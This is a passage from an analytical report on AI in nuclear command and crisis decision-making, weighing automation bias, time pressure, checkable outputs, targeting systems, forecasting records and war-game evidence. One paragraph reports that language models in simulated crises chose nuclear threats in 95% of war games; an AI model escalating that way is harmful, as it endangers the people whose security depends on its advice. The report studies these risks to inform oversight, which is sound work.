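Amoroso and colleagues also argue that when machines work quickly, commanders expect the people using them to keep up. Their evidence comes from reports on the war in Gaza that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in 2023 and 2024, based on anonymous Israeli sources. According to one source, software raised the output of potential targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. Staff who reviewed the targets felt that their superiors judged them by how many they produced. Another source described spending about 20 seconds on each person the system had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

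If the reports are accurate, the officers hurried because their commanders wanted them to keep up with the software, not because the enemy had left them less time. But they were reviewing targets in bulk, and a president has no quota to meet. The pressure would more probably fall on the staff who prepare the briefing, and the president might never know how quickly they had worked.

The argument also fits slow crises better than missile attacks. In a missile attack, the missile's flight time sets the deadline, and faster analysis cannot change it. In a crisis that lasts for days, the deadline depends largely on what people expect. A president who receives options within two minutes, as General Cotton hopes, may feel obliged to answer sooner than one who waits two hours for them.

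Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives the opposing view. Time pressure pushes people towards snap judgements, so faster detection could leave more room for careful thought. Users may also choose to slow down. Johnson cites a 2024 war game about Taiwan, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, in which leaders delayed decisions to examine the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations.

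### What has support from observation

Horowitz, who oversaw policy on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks there is too little evidence to settle the argument either way. Several sceptics say much the same about their own work. Saltini and Pan call the discussion "largely speculative", and Erskine and Miller use "speculative" to describe their expectation that AI will increasingly inform decisions to go to war.

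The best-supported claim is that people can trust automation too much, which both laboratory experiments and accident investigations have found. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft while human operators were nominally in control. Scharre uses the case to show that a person in the loop may not understand what the machine is doing. The case is a fair comparison for a warning centre, where operators also watch a screen under time pressure, but a weaker one for a president, who hears from several advisers and can question them.

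There is also some evidence that language models escalate crises. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of war games. Threatening strikes is less serious than using nuclear weapons, which is what Peters said the models did.

The rest of the argument is mostly inference. No public case shows an AI error passing from a conventional intelligence system into a nuclear decision, or two rival systems driving each other towards war. Johnson illustrates synthetic foresight with fictional crises that he wrote with the help of ChatGPT and other language models. These scenarios explain the mechanisms clearly but can't show how likely those mechanisms are to occur. The lack of public cases is less reassuring because a government that had come close to such a mistake might keep it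 secret.

Two findings count against the idea that militaries are handing nuclear judgement over to AI. AI Frontiers notes that all sides used AI heavily in the 2026 war with Iran, and that nobody has linked AI to the decision to start the war. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. These findings are much less relevant to Shanahan's concern, because the study would not have counted an ordinary intelligence tool as a nuclear project.

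False confidence may also vary between people and over time. Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, suggests that leaders who think flexibly in probabilities will handle a machine's advice differently from those who hold to a fixed doctrine. Horowitz expects users of a new technology to trust it too much at first, then too little, and to calibrate their trust as they gain experience. For nuclear crises, that experience would have to come from training, exercises and other uses of AI. Horowitz also argues that states confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack can wait until a technology is proven. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may feel less able to wait.

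## The case for relying on AI only where its output can be checked

Optimists and sceptics often have different uses of AI in mind. The optimists' strongest examples involve sensors and satellite images, while the sceptics worry most about forecasts of an adversary's intentions. A third group therefore judges each use separately, by how much harm a mistake would do and whether a person could check the output before acting on it.

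Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear policy specialist, argues for relying on AI only where its output can be checked in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). He observes that arguments about AI and nuclear weapons become less "theological" once experts discuss particular applications. Someone who opposes automation in nuclear operations may not object to software that predicts when a machine part will fail.

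### Lin's five principles

Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, gives the fullest version of this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. He begins with the principle that people remain the most important element in nuclear command. Governments have promised to keep a human in the loop, but Lin thinks the promise is too vague. He imagines a chain in which software does everything from processing the first satellite reading to producing a high-confidence recommendation, which a president then accepts or rejects. This loop includes a human, but the president has only the information the system supplied. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control". Nobody has defined them exactly, but governments that use them at least have to consider what the person is there to do.

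Lin's next principle is to judge AI together with a country's weapons and plans. The same false warning would do less harm in a country that has no silo-based missiles to launch before an attack lands.

Lin also advises governments not to count on treaties that limit AI in nuclear systems. Satellites can detect the construction of silos and submarines, but they can't show what a computer program does. On-site inspectors would struggle too, because a determined state could disguise the purpose of its code. Though pessimistic about binding limits, Lin welcomes informal talks between experts from nuclear states.

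Lin thinks AI can also strengthen human control. The Pentagon continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for problems such as drug misuse or financial trouble. AI could flag cases for a person to review, or help identify authorised staff at security gates by the way they walk.

The remaining principle is that a country can reduce the risks of its own AI by choosing where to use it. Lin gives six conditions that make a use less risky, and the table applies them to three uses. Lin himself treats maintenance as low-risk and judgements of intent as inherently risky, but the individual ratings in the table are approximate.

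| Condition | Predicting when parts will fail | Detecting a missile launch | Judging whether an adversary means to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Yes | No | No |
| Businesses do something similar | Yes | In part | Hardly |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Minutes at most | Depends on the crisis |
| Engineers can compare results with the facts | Yes | Yes, using tests and space launches | Rarely |
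| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes | If operators can still read the sensors | If analysts still make their own assessments |
| Someone can limit the damage if it fails | Yes | Until a leader acts on it | Until a leader acts on it |

Lin argues that a use of AI makes more sense the more of these conditions it meets, without weighing the conditions against each other. Counting them works as a first filter, but a use with a serious failing could still score well because it has several minor merits. The count also obscures the difference between checking the system before a crisis, which engineers can do if they can compare its results with the facts, and checking a particular answer during one, which people can do if they have time to review it. A launch detector allows plenty of the first kind of checking and little of the second, while a forecast of intent may allow neither.

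A check also has to use information that the output was not based on. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which caused a false alarm. A realistic tape contains the readings that sensors would produce in a real attack, so Lin thinks an AI system that merged all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported an attack. To catch the error, someone had to use information from outside that data.

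### From a principle to a procedure

In February 2025, the Federation of American Scientists organised a workshop with 30 specialists in AI and nuclear policy. Presenters were more worried about AI outputs that are meant to support a rapid decision and that nobody can validate than about outputs that people can validate and use without time pressure.

Early warning doesn't fit neatly into either group. Participants counted it among the low-stakes uses when older, rule-based software merges the data, even though warning crews have only minutes to work. They saw more risk once they discussed generative AI. They seem to have considered how predictable the software was as well as how much time its users had.

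The workshop participants knew of no process for deciding which proposed uses were acceptable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes one. STRATCOM, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices and the agency responsible for nuclear warheads would write a common framework. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it, with stricter oversight where failure could lead to escalation.

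The assessors would measure how often a model presents false information as fact when given data like the data it would handle in use. They would observe how far operators defer to it when tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks to see how the software and its operators respond. Testing the operators is especially useful, because a rule that people must check the output does little good if exhausted people don't follow it.

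Congress has since ordered something similar for the whole Pentagon. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, a summary by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the level of assessment should depend on the risk of each use. The law is not specific to nuclear warning, so officials would still have to decide what evidence to require for nuclear uses.

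In *Trust by Design?*, a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, Marijan (2025) describes trust as "assured reliance", meaning reliance that rests on clear claims, evidence for them and people who are accountable if the claims turn out to be false. A hypothetical clear claim would be "this detector misses fewer than one in a thousand launches of known missile types in clear weather", rather than "the system is trustworthy". Engineers could support the claim with test results, and a named official could take responsibility for approving the detector within those limits. A leader's staff would also know that the claim did not cover new missile types or cloudy weather.

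Marijan applies the idea to machines, organisations and relations between states. She proposes that armed forces assess how each tool affects human judgement before they use it in decisions about force. The assessment would cover the operators' workload, how the tool can fail and who has authority to stop it. Good evidence about one's own system doesn't reassure a rival who suspects the evidence is false, and Marijan accepts that her approach cannot solve strategic deception.

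### A lead or a finding

How staff use an output can matter as much as which software they choose. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which policy and AI specialists advised leaders during a crisis among four fictional countries. One technical expert distinguished between using an algorithm to generate hypotheses, where somebody still has to verify a predicted attack, and using the same algorithm to verify hypotheses, where staff treat its prediction as already confirmed.

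The technical participants generally thought that using the algorithm to generate hypotheses was more defensible. They wanted its reasoning to be visible so that a person would know where to start checking. They reached this preference through discussion, and the exercise did not compare how well decisions turned out under each approach. But a worked example with invented figures suggests they were right.

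Suppose software scans satellite images of a rival's missile base. It flags 90 per cent of real fuelling operations but raises a false alert on 5 per cent of days without fuelling. Analysts think there is a 2 per cent chance of fuelling on any given day. Over 10,000 days, the software would correctly flag 180 of the 200 days with fuelling and wrongly flag 490 of the other 9,800. Only 180 of its 670 alerts, or 27 per cent, would be correct.

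The software raises an alert for "possible missile fuelling", and the duty officer treats it as a lead. An analyst considers what else would be visible if the alert were true, and asks for a radar satellite to look for fuel trucks when it passes over in 90 minutes. The radar would detect trucks in 80 per cent of real fuelling operations and on 10 per cent of other days. The chance of fuelling would rise from 27 per cent to about 75 per cent if the radar finds trucks, and fall to about 8 per cent if it doesn't. In the meantime, the commander can take precautions that the rival cannot see.

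Suppose the duty officer instead treats the same alert as a finding. It appears in a flashing red box reading "missile launch preparation detected", which Wolfsthal points out conveys much more urgency than a green one reading "missile fueling identified". The officer reports that the rival is preparing to launch and leaves out the 27 per cent figure. Other analysts start looking for signs that fit, and ordinary delivery trucks begin to seem suspicious. Someone asks a language model whether the reports point to a launch, and the model outputs yes because the reports all repeat the first alert. By the time the radar satellite passes over, the commander may have dispersed bombers in plain view of the rival.

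The software performed identically each time, but in the second case the staff treated a chance of about one in four as a fact. Treating alerts as leads still has drawbacks. If the fuelling is real, the check uses up 90 minutes. Software watching 20 bases would also produce about one false alert a day, and following up each one would take an analyst and perhaps a satellite.

Real cases seldom provide such a clean comparison. Agahi cites the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. But the United States has not disclosed whether AI was used in that strike, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*. The case therefore isn't yet evidence of what a better check would have prevented.

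### When there is no time to check

Leaders most want help when they have no time to check it, which is a problem for the conditional view. Speed is a large part of AI's appeal to commanders. Arab News reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said AI tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Under a rule against relying on unchecked output, leaders could lose such tools just when they seem most useful.

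Requiring a person to approve an AI system's output doesn't ensure that anyone has checked it. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists workshop, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute doubts that anyone could independently verify an AI system's conclusions during a missile's flight. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The person pressing the button may lack the time, information or ability to challenge the recommendation.

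In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) thinks developments over the past year have worsened the risk he described earlier, of AI outside the nuclear system shaping what commanders believe. Even a president with time to check might then only be comparing one AI-influenced report with another.

In the shortest crises, it is more reasonable to count checks made beforehand than to do without AI, though supporters of the conditional view could argue for doing without it. A rule requiring checks during the crisis would exclude most of the existing warning system along with the AI, because a president with seven minutes can't check the radar operators' work either. A president could rely on a launch detector with a long and well-measured record, provided the record predicts how it will perform in a real attack. A forecast of an adversary's intentions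 has no such record and should carry little weight in those seven minutes.

What people may do with an unchecked output can also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If a monitoring system reports that a dam is failing, a mayor should start the evacuation before anyone has inspected the dam, because a needless evacuation does far less harm than a flood in a full town. An unchecked missile alert could justify waking the president or moving the president to safety, but it could not justify a launch. If the president dismissed a real attack, the United States could lose its silo missiles but could still respond with its submarines, whereas launching in response to a false alarm would start a nuclear war.

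Participants at the workshop pointed out that governments can also give leaders more time without using AI, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with changes in doctrine, organisation or simpler technology before adopting it. Giving up silo missiles would be one such change, although Lin takes no position on whether the United States should do so. Participants in the exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran thought it essential that AI, where governments do adopt it, give leaders more time to look for false alarms and deliberate deception.

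The objection therefore shows that a rule requiring someone to check every output on the spot is unworkable. In the last minutes before impact, the case for relying on AI only where its output can be checked depends almost entirely on testing done in advance. The case is much stronger in crises that last hours or days, when staff still have time to check the output by satellite.

### What the three views disagree about

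The three views differ mainly in how they answer five questions:

- Does AI give a leader more time to think, or do extra checks and faster opponents use that time up?
- Do people under pressure trust these systems about as much as they should?
- Can tests in peacetime show how an opaque model will perform in a crisis?
- Can staff establish quickly enough that the data behind an assessment is genuine and current?
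- Can rival states reassure each other about systems that neither can inspect?

Those who expect AI to help leaders need mostly favourable answers to the first four questions. Sceptics doubt that people will trust the systems appropriately or that anyone can test them well enough. The conditional view can hold even if the answers are good for some uses and poor for others, but it needs staff who will carry out the checks during a crisis.

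## Whether AI gives leaders better information and more time

A briefing can reach a leader sooner without being more accurate, or the reverse, so evidence of one gain is not evidence of the other. Speed is fairly easy to measure by timing how long a briefing takes to prepare. Measuring accuracy requires finding out afterwards what was really happening, which is routine for rainfall but very hard for an adversary's intentions.

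Partly for that reason, most of the evidence on the quality of information comes from weather forecasting and disaster response, while armed forces mostly publish figures on speed. Crises between nuclear states have produced little reliable evidence on either quality or speed.

### Floods, storms and damage maps

SAPEA, which draws on Europe's science academies, reviewed the evidence on AI in civil emergencies for the European Commission in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025). It concluded that AI does best at standardised tasks with plenty of data, in frequent disasters such as floods, wildfires and droughts.

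SAPEA reports that AI weather models are in many cases more accurate than conventional ones, because they can use statistical patterns that physical theory leaves out. Conventional models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, while AI models learn from past records how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another.

SAPEA also writes that AI global weather forecasts, including those of tropical cyclone tracks, outperform the best conventional models "by up to 10 days". This probably means that AI forecasts are better up to ten days ahead, not that they would give a mayor ten more days of warning.

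Better accuracy can still give leaders more time. In an example with invented figures, a coastal city evacuates only when forecasters can predict a cyclone's track to within 100 kilometres. If the old model reaches that accuracy 48 hours before landfall and the new one reaches it 60 hours before, the mayor gains 12 hours. The mayor could also wait until the usual 48 hours, when the new model would be even more accurate, and evacuate fewer districts. Someone has to choose whether to use the improvement for more time or for more precision.

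SAPEA declines to give AI tools general scores because their performance depends on the hazard, the place, the available data and the users. A flood model that works well in one river basin may fail in another, so a mayor needs figures for the river in question. Those figures must include both lead time and error rates, because a forecaster can always warn earlier by acting on weaker evidence. The table compares two hypothetical systems over the same ten floods.

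| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Typical warning time | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Floods with a warning | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| False alarms | 4 | 12 |
| Share of warnings that a flood followed | 67% | 43% |

The new system doubles the warning time and detects one more flood, but most of its warnings are false. A town that can evacuate easily would probably prefer it, but one that has to move a hospital for every warning might not.

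AI does worse where the past is a poor guide. Severe disasters and nuclear crises are rare, and climate change alters the patterns that a model has learned. SAPEA notes some progress in forecasting very rare cyclones but still sees value in running AI models alongside conventional ones, which often perform better on unprecedented events. When the two disagree, forecasters at least learn how uncertain they should be.

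After a disaster, image-recognition software can search satellite and drone pictures for damaged buildings and roads in near real time. This clearly saves time, but it is less certain how much decision-makers benefit, because SAPEA reports that civil protection services still mostly look at raw drone photographs and video. Newer methods that use language models to detect damage need further testing.

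The quality of information is hardest to judge when nobody can check it on the ground. SAPEA describes a comparison of two methods for ranking the communes of Burkina Faso by how vulnerable their people are. INFORM, an established index, combines indicators according to theory, while the other method derives the relationships between them from the data. Both used the same datasets, yet many of the communes that INFORM ranked as most vulnerable ranked as least vulnerable under the other method, and vice versa. Vulnerability cannot be measured directly, as the depth of a flood can, so the comparison could not show which ranking was right. The data-driven method also took longer to compute and was harder to interpret. An official who received only one ranking could not have told from it how heavily the result depended on the method.

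SAPEA advises against using AI for decisions that trade some people's interests against those of others. A model might estimate that opening a spillway would lower the water in a city by 40 centimetres and flood 200 farmhouses, but it cannot determine whether that trade-off is acceptable. SAPEA would also look for alternatives to AI in unprecedented crises, in situations that depend on local knowledge, and in work that depends on trust between people. It reads the European Union's AI Act as ruling out fully automatic decisions in high-risk emergency tasks, such as dispatching ambulances, however little time there is.

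SAPEA has less evidence on language models because few studies cover their use in crises, so it draws on research about language models in general. That research confirmed that models can invent information and found that training them on human feedback narrows the range of their output. This is a particular drawback in a crisis, when the unlikely scenario may be the one that matters. The source material can also be poor. One study that SAPEA cites called humanitarian situation reports "fundamentally confused". All of this research dates from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved since, but a better model would still have to work from those reports.

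### Faster targeting

The Maven Smart System combines image recognition with data from many sources to help military staff identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports, using a 2024 study by Probasco, that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps using Maven performed about as well as the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war.

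Kahn and colleagues also write that Maven cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. Going from 2,000 staff to 20 is the same ratio, so the figure may describe staffing rather than time. Using fewer people does not necessarily make the work faster. The comparison also spans about two decades, in which sensors, networks and computers all improved.

The war with Iran provides better evidence on time. It began in late February 2026, according to *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, write that Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it used to take. Admiral Cooper claimed that AI cut the time to seconds, but only for some processes, so the two accounts may describe different steps. Kahn and colleagues consider such systems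 a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

None of this shows that commanders made better decisions. A host for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, complained while introducing an interview with Manson that the US government will not tell the public what the main AI systems do or whether they work. To judge the quality of the decisions, an outsider would need to know how often Maven identified an object correctly, how many civilians the strikes harmed compared with what planners expected, and whether the strikes served their purpose. The number of targets attacked per day measures none of these things. A count of strikes would include the one on the school in Minab like any other, whether or not AI played any part in it.

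Faster targeting is also very weak evidence that AI can help a president judge an adversary's intentions, which is much harder than locating a missile launcher.

### The India–Pakistan crisis of May 2025

The reports about Pakistani bases that Johnson cites in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* do seem to show AI clarifying an adversary's behaviour. They probably came from Rhombus, an American company that sells AI forecasting for defence. According to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, Rhombus officials told Politico that the company had helped calm a flare-up between the two countries and had identified activity at Pakistani bases that people could have mistaken for nuclear escalation.

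This is the kind of help Holmes and Wheeler hope for, but the evidence comes from the company that sells the tool. The quoted remark omits who received the analysis, what they believed before and what they did differently afterward, so outsiders cannot tell whether the analysis changed a decision or confirmed what officials already thought.

The flare-up was probably the fighting of May 2025, when there was good reason to worry about nuclear signals. Both governments denied reports that Pakistan's Nuclear Command Authority had met and that India had struck a Pakistani nuclear storage site, according to Chatham House's *India–Pakistan ceasefire remains shaky, with relations unlikely to return to status quo*. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* reports that, for the first time, India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan and Pakistan fired conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles at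 India. Analysts and software therefore had no earlier exchange of that kind to compare it with.

The fighting ended on 10 May. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), based on interviews with 30 experts and former officials, reports that the two countries' directors of military operations agreed to a ceasefire over their hotline, after diplomacy that included the United States. Rhombus's analysis could have contributed, for example by reassuring an American official who was pressing both sides to stop, but the hotline and the diplomacy are enough to explain the ceasefire.

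In Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni says that about 23 applications gave the Indian Army a shared picture of operations, intelligence and logistics. AI merged data from many sensors and helped staff review events from the previous three hours. Another tool, trained on about 26 years of data, tracked the other side's sensors and the units they belonged to, with what Sahni called "over 90 per cent accuracy".

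That figure would be more useful with a definition, because recognising a known radar's signal nine times out of ten is much easier than correctly placing its unit that often. Sahni's examples also concern the battlefield, and none involves interpreting Pakistan's nuclear signals.

AI also made the same crisis harder to understand. After India struck Pakistan on 10 May, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute concluded that such disinformation could easily have prolonged the conflict and possibly led to a nuclear confrontation, The Tribune reports. It is not clear that any leader believed the fakes, so the harm AI nearly caused is about as hard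 to establish as the harm Rhombus says it prevented. Even so, checking the fakes would have taken some staff time.

### Reading a forecaster's record

The New Republic reports that Rhombus's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were accurate. The magazine remarks that this may not be accurate enough for a decision to start a nuclear conflict. More fundamentally, nobody can interpret the figure without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

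Suppose a country tests a missile on one day in 20. Someone who predicts "no test tomorrow" every day will be right 95 per cent of the time and will never give a useful warning. An accuracy of 78 per cent would look poor on that question, but it might be excellent on a harder one, such as which of five bases a missile unit will move to next week.

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which avoids part of this problem:

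Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 5 per cent chance of a missile test every day would score 0.0475. A system that gave 60 per cent on the eve of each test and 2 per cent on every other day would score about 0.008. The gap between those scores is a fair measure of what the system adds, because a forecaster can't achieve it by repeating the usual rate.

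Striking successes are weak evidence by comparison. Stanley McChrystal, a retired American general who advises Rhombus, has written that the company predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine better than the US national security apparatus did. But American officials had publicly warned of the invasion for weeks, and a company that makes tens of thousands of predictions a year will have some impressive successes to cite.

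It is unclear in which direction AI forecasts of conflict would tend to err. Johnson expects them to lean towards escalation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, an account of the think tank's 2023 crisis games, argues nearly the opposite: because wars are so rare, a system trained on past military movements would usually classify a new movement as routine.

Each argument could be right about a different kind of software. A language model learns from books and articles in which crises often end in war, while a classifier may learn from years of observations in which no attack occurred. The classifier would raise fewer false alarms but would be more likely to miss a real attack.

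### Slowing down over Taiwan

Even good software may not save leaders time if they stop to question it. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a Carnegie Endowment exercise in which China blockades Taiwan. The organisers offered participants an AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences. The participants immediately wanted to know more about how it worked. They would not have much confidence in a recommendation until they understood the reasons for it, and they also wanted to compare it with the views of the human experts in the room.

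Johnson describes the participants as leaders, but they were technology and regional experts, and the assistant was hypothetical, so their behaviour is only modest evidence of what a president would do. It is still plausible, because officials who have never used a tool will want to know how far to trust it, and a crisis leaves little time to find out. Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend that officials train with such tools in advance, which would let them do some of this questioning when they have more time.

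Training would not remove every delay, because AI systems produce new material as well as sorting what exists, and somebody has to weigh and authenticate what they produce. The exercise also considered a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Even if officials in Washington dismissed it, members of Congress and the public might demand a tougher response before anyone had proved it false.

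Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that slower decisions could lose the United States the initiative, but that the extra time might be justified if an AI assistant challenged the favoured plan or widened the set of options. People tend to fix on the first option they hear, and software could show them others. But AI could also narrow the discussion. One participant compared having it in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, meaning that junior analysts might hesitate to contradict it.

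An AI system that the Defense Department built might also recommend different actions from one built outside the government. Since the best-funded departments would probably have the most capable systems, a president could hear the military's assumptions more clearly than the diplomats' without knowing why.

The CSIS games had a stricter design, but they tested how uncertainty about a rival's use of AI affects crisis decisions. Twenty-nine players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, responded to a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups. It told one group how much AI the rival used and left the other uncertain. Each player then chose three responses from a menu of 24.

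CSIS ran games with 29 players and varied what each group knew about a rival's AI. It found no statistically significant difference between the groups' first responses, and more than 60 per cent of each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomatic and economic measures. But players who were uncertain about the rival's AI sought more diplomatic contact. With so few players, the games could have detected only a very large effect. They also did not test whether AI advice improved players' decisions.

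### Who keeps the saved minutes

If AI makes briefings faster to prepare, staff may spend the saved time checking its output, as Amoroso and colleagues expect. The leader would then have no more time than before but might receive better information, which could be the best use of the time saved. A larger workload may also take up that time. In a hypothetical example, an officer who reviews 20 proposed targets in a ten-hour shift has 30 minutes for each. If software raises the number to 200, the officer has three minutes for each. Messmer reports a similar concern about target selection, where people may lack both the time and the autonomy to assess what AI recommends.

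Accounts differ on how far this happened in Gaza. The reports that Amoroso and colleagues relied on described reviews of about 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and that the use of the software reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. In both accounts, commanders had to decide how much checking was enough, however fast the software was.

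An organisation can also use the gain to cut staff. A cell of 20 is much cheaper than one of 2,000, but it has fewer people to notice when something looks wrong. SAPEA warns that handing more tasks to machines can reduce performance in a crisis, because people lose track of the situation and coordination between them breaks down.

Military doctrine can also reduce the time leaders have. The New Republic describes growing American interest in "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop a missile before launch through cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes on the launcher. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome missile-defence programme, has said that such counterattacks will be a core part of the programme. The magazine argues that AI could make these operations easier and so leave less time for phone calls and meetings.

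An example with invented figures shows how that could happen. A mobile launcher can fire 90 minutes after leaving its shelter, and an American strike needs 30 minutes to reach it. If analysts take 70 minutes to find and identify the launcher, a strike would arrive ten minutes too late, so nobody asks the president to order one. If AI cuts the analysis to 20 minutes, a strike becomes possible, and the president faces a new deadline, with 40 minutes to decide whether to attack a launcher that may only be on exercise.

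The adversary may react too. Shanahan, quoted in The New Republic, warns that continuous AI surveillance of nuclear forces could make a state doubt that it could still retaliate after an attack, giving it more reason to strike first. The state might keep its launchers dispersed or prepare them to fire more quickly, which would reduce the 40 minutes.

If the government's doctrine instead ruled out attacking launchers before they fired, the same software would give the president those 50 minutes as extra warning, to consult advisers or call the other side. Whether AI gives leaders more time therefore depends at least as much on what governments plan to do with early information as on how quickly they receive it.

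### What would settle the matter

Timing the software alone cannot settle these questions. A better test would apply the random assignment used in the CSIS games to AI advice. Teams of experienced officials, each with a staff and someone playing the leader, would face simulated crises, half of them real attacks and half false alarms. Some teams would receive an AI-assisted briefing and others an ordinary one, and the organisers would separately vary how long the leader had to decide. The table gives invented results for the false alarms.

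| Leaders who ordered a launch by mistake | 7 minutes to decide | 10 minutes to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary briefing | 20% | 15% |
| AI-assisted briefing | 17% | 12% |

In this example, three extra minutes reduce mistaken launches by five percentage points with either briefing, and the AI-assisted briefing reduces them by three points with either deadline. A test that gave some teams both AI and extra time, and other teams neither, could not separate the two effects. The organisers would also need to report results for real attacks separately, because waiting during a real attack is a different mistake from launching on a false alarm.

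Before they decide, the leaders should state how likely they think an attack is. The organisers could then use the Brier score to measure how the briefing affected the leaders' understanding. The decisions alone may not reveal this, because a cautious leader may make the right decision despite a misleading briefing, and a reckless one may ignore an excellent briefing.

In another set of games, the organisers would fix only the missile's arrival time and let each staff choose when to brief the leader. They would then measure whether the leader got the time that AI saved or the staff used it for extra checks and meetings.

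Such a test would need far more people than the existing exercises had. The organisers would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mistaken launches from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. They could use fewer teams by having each one play several crises, but the teams would learn from one game to the next. With either design, the players would know that no real missiles were coming.

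Flood agencies could test a new system by introducing it in randomly chosen river basins a year or two before the others, then comparing warning times, missed floods and false alarms. They should also record when mayors ordered evacuations, because an extra 12 hours of warning does not help if the evacuation order goes out no earlier than before.

Nuclear commands could use the exercises they already hold to record when the software produced its assessment, when the leader heard it and how long the leader then deliberated. Comparing those times before and after they introduce a new tool would show whether any time it saved went to deliberation, though this would be much weaker evidence than a randomised test.

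## Whether people trust these systems too much or too little

A more accurate briefing helps only if the people who receive it give it the right weight. Experiments have found both too much trust in machines and too little. In some, people abandoned correct judgements because a machine disagreed with them. In others, people rejected information from a machine when they would have accepted the same information from a person.

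To say that someone trusts a system too much, a researcher has to know how accurate both of them are. Imagine that an officer and a program each decide whether an aircraft is hostile, and that they disagree. Exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, then

chance that the program is right = q(1 − p) ÷ [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

where p is the officer's accuracy and q is the program's. For an officer who is right 70 per cent of the time and a program that is right 90 per cent of the time, the answer is 79 per cent, so the officer should usually give way. If the program is also right 70 per cent of the time, the chances are even. If it is right only half the time, they fall to 30 per cent. Changing one's answer is therefore sensible in the first case and usually a mistake in the last. Most of the experiments below measured how often people gave way, but the participants had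 little or no evidence of how accurate the program was.

### Civilians and cadets identify aircraft

The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), is based on a 2022 survey of about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten more in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and saw only part of the aircraft. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

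Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Random advice would contradict them about half the time, so they may have switched to the advised answer in as many as 46 per cent of disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. In their model, people with the lowest combined score have a 20 per cent chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice. The chance rises to 25 per cent for people with a little more background and drops to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

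The curve shows how readily people followed the AI, but not whether they were right to. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Anyone who did that badly and believed the AI was fairly good had good reason to defer to it. The right-hand end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

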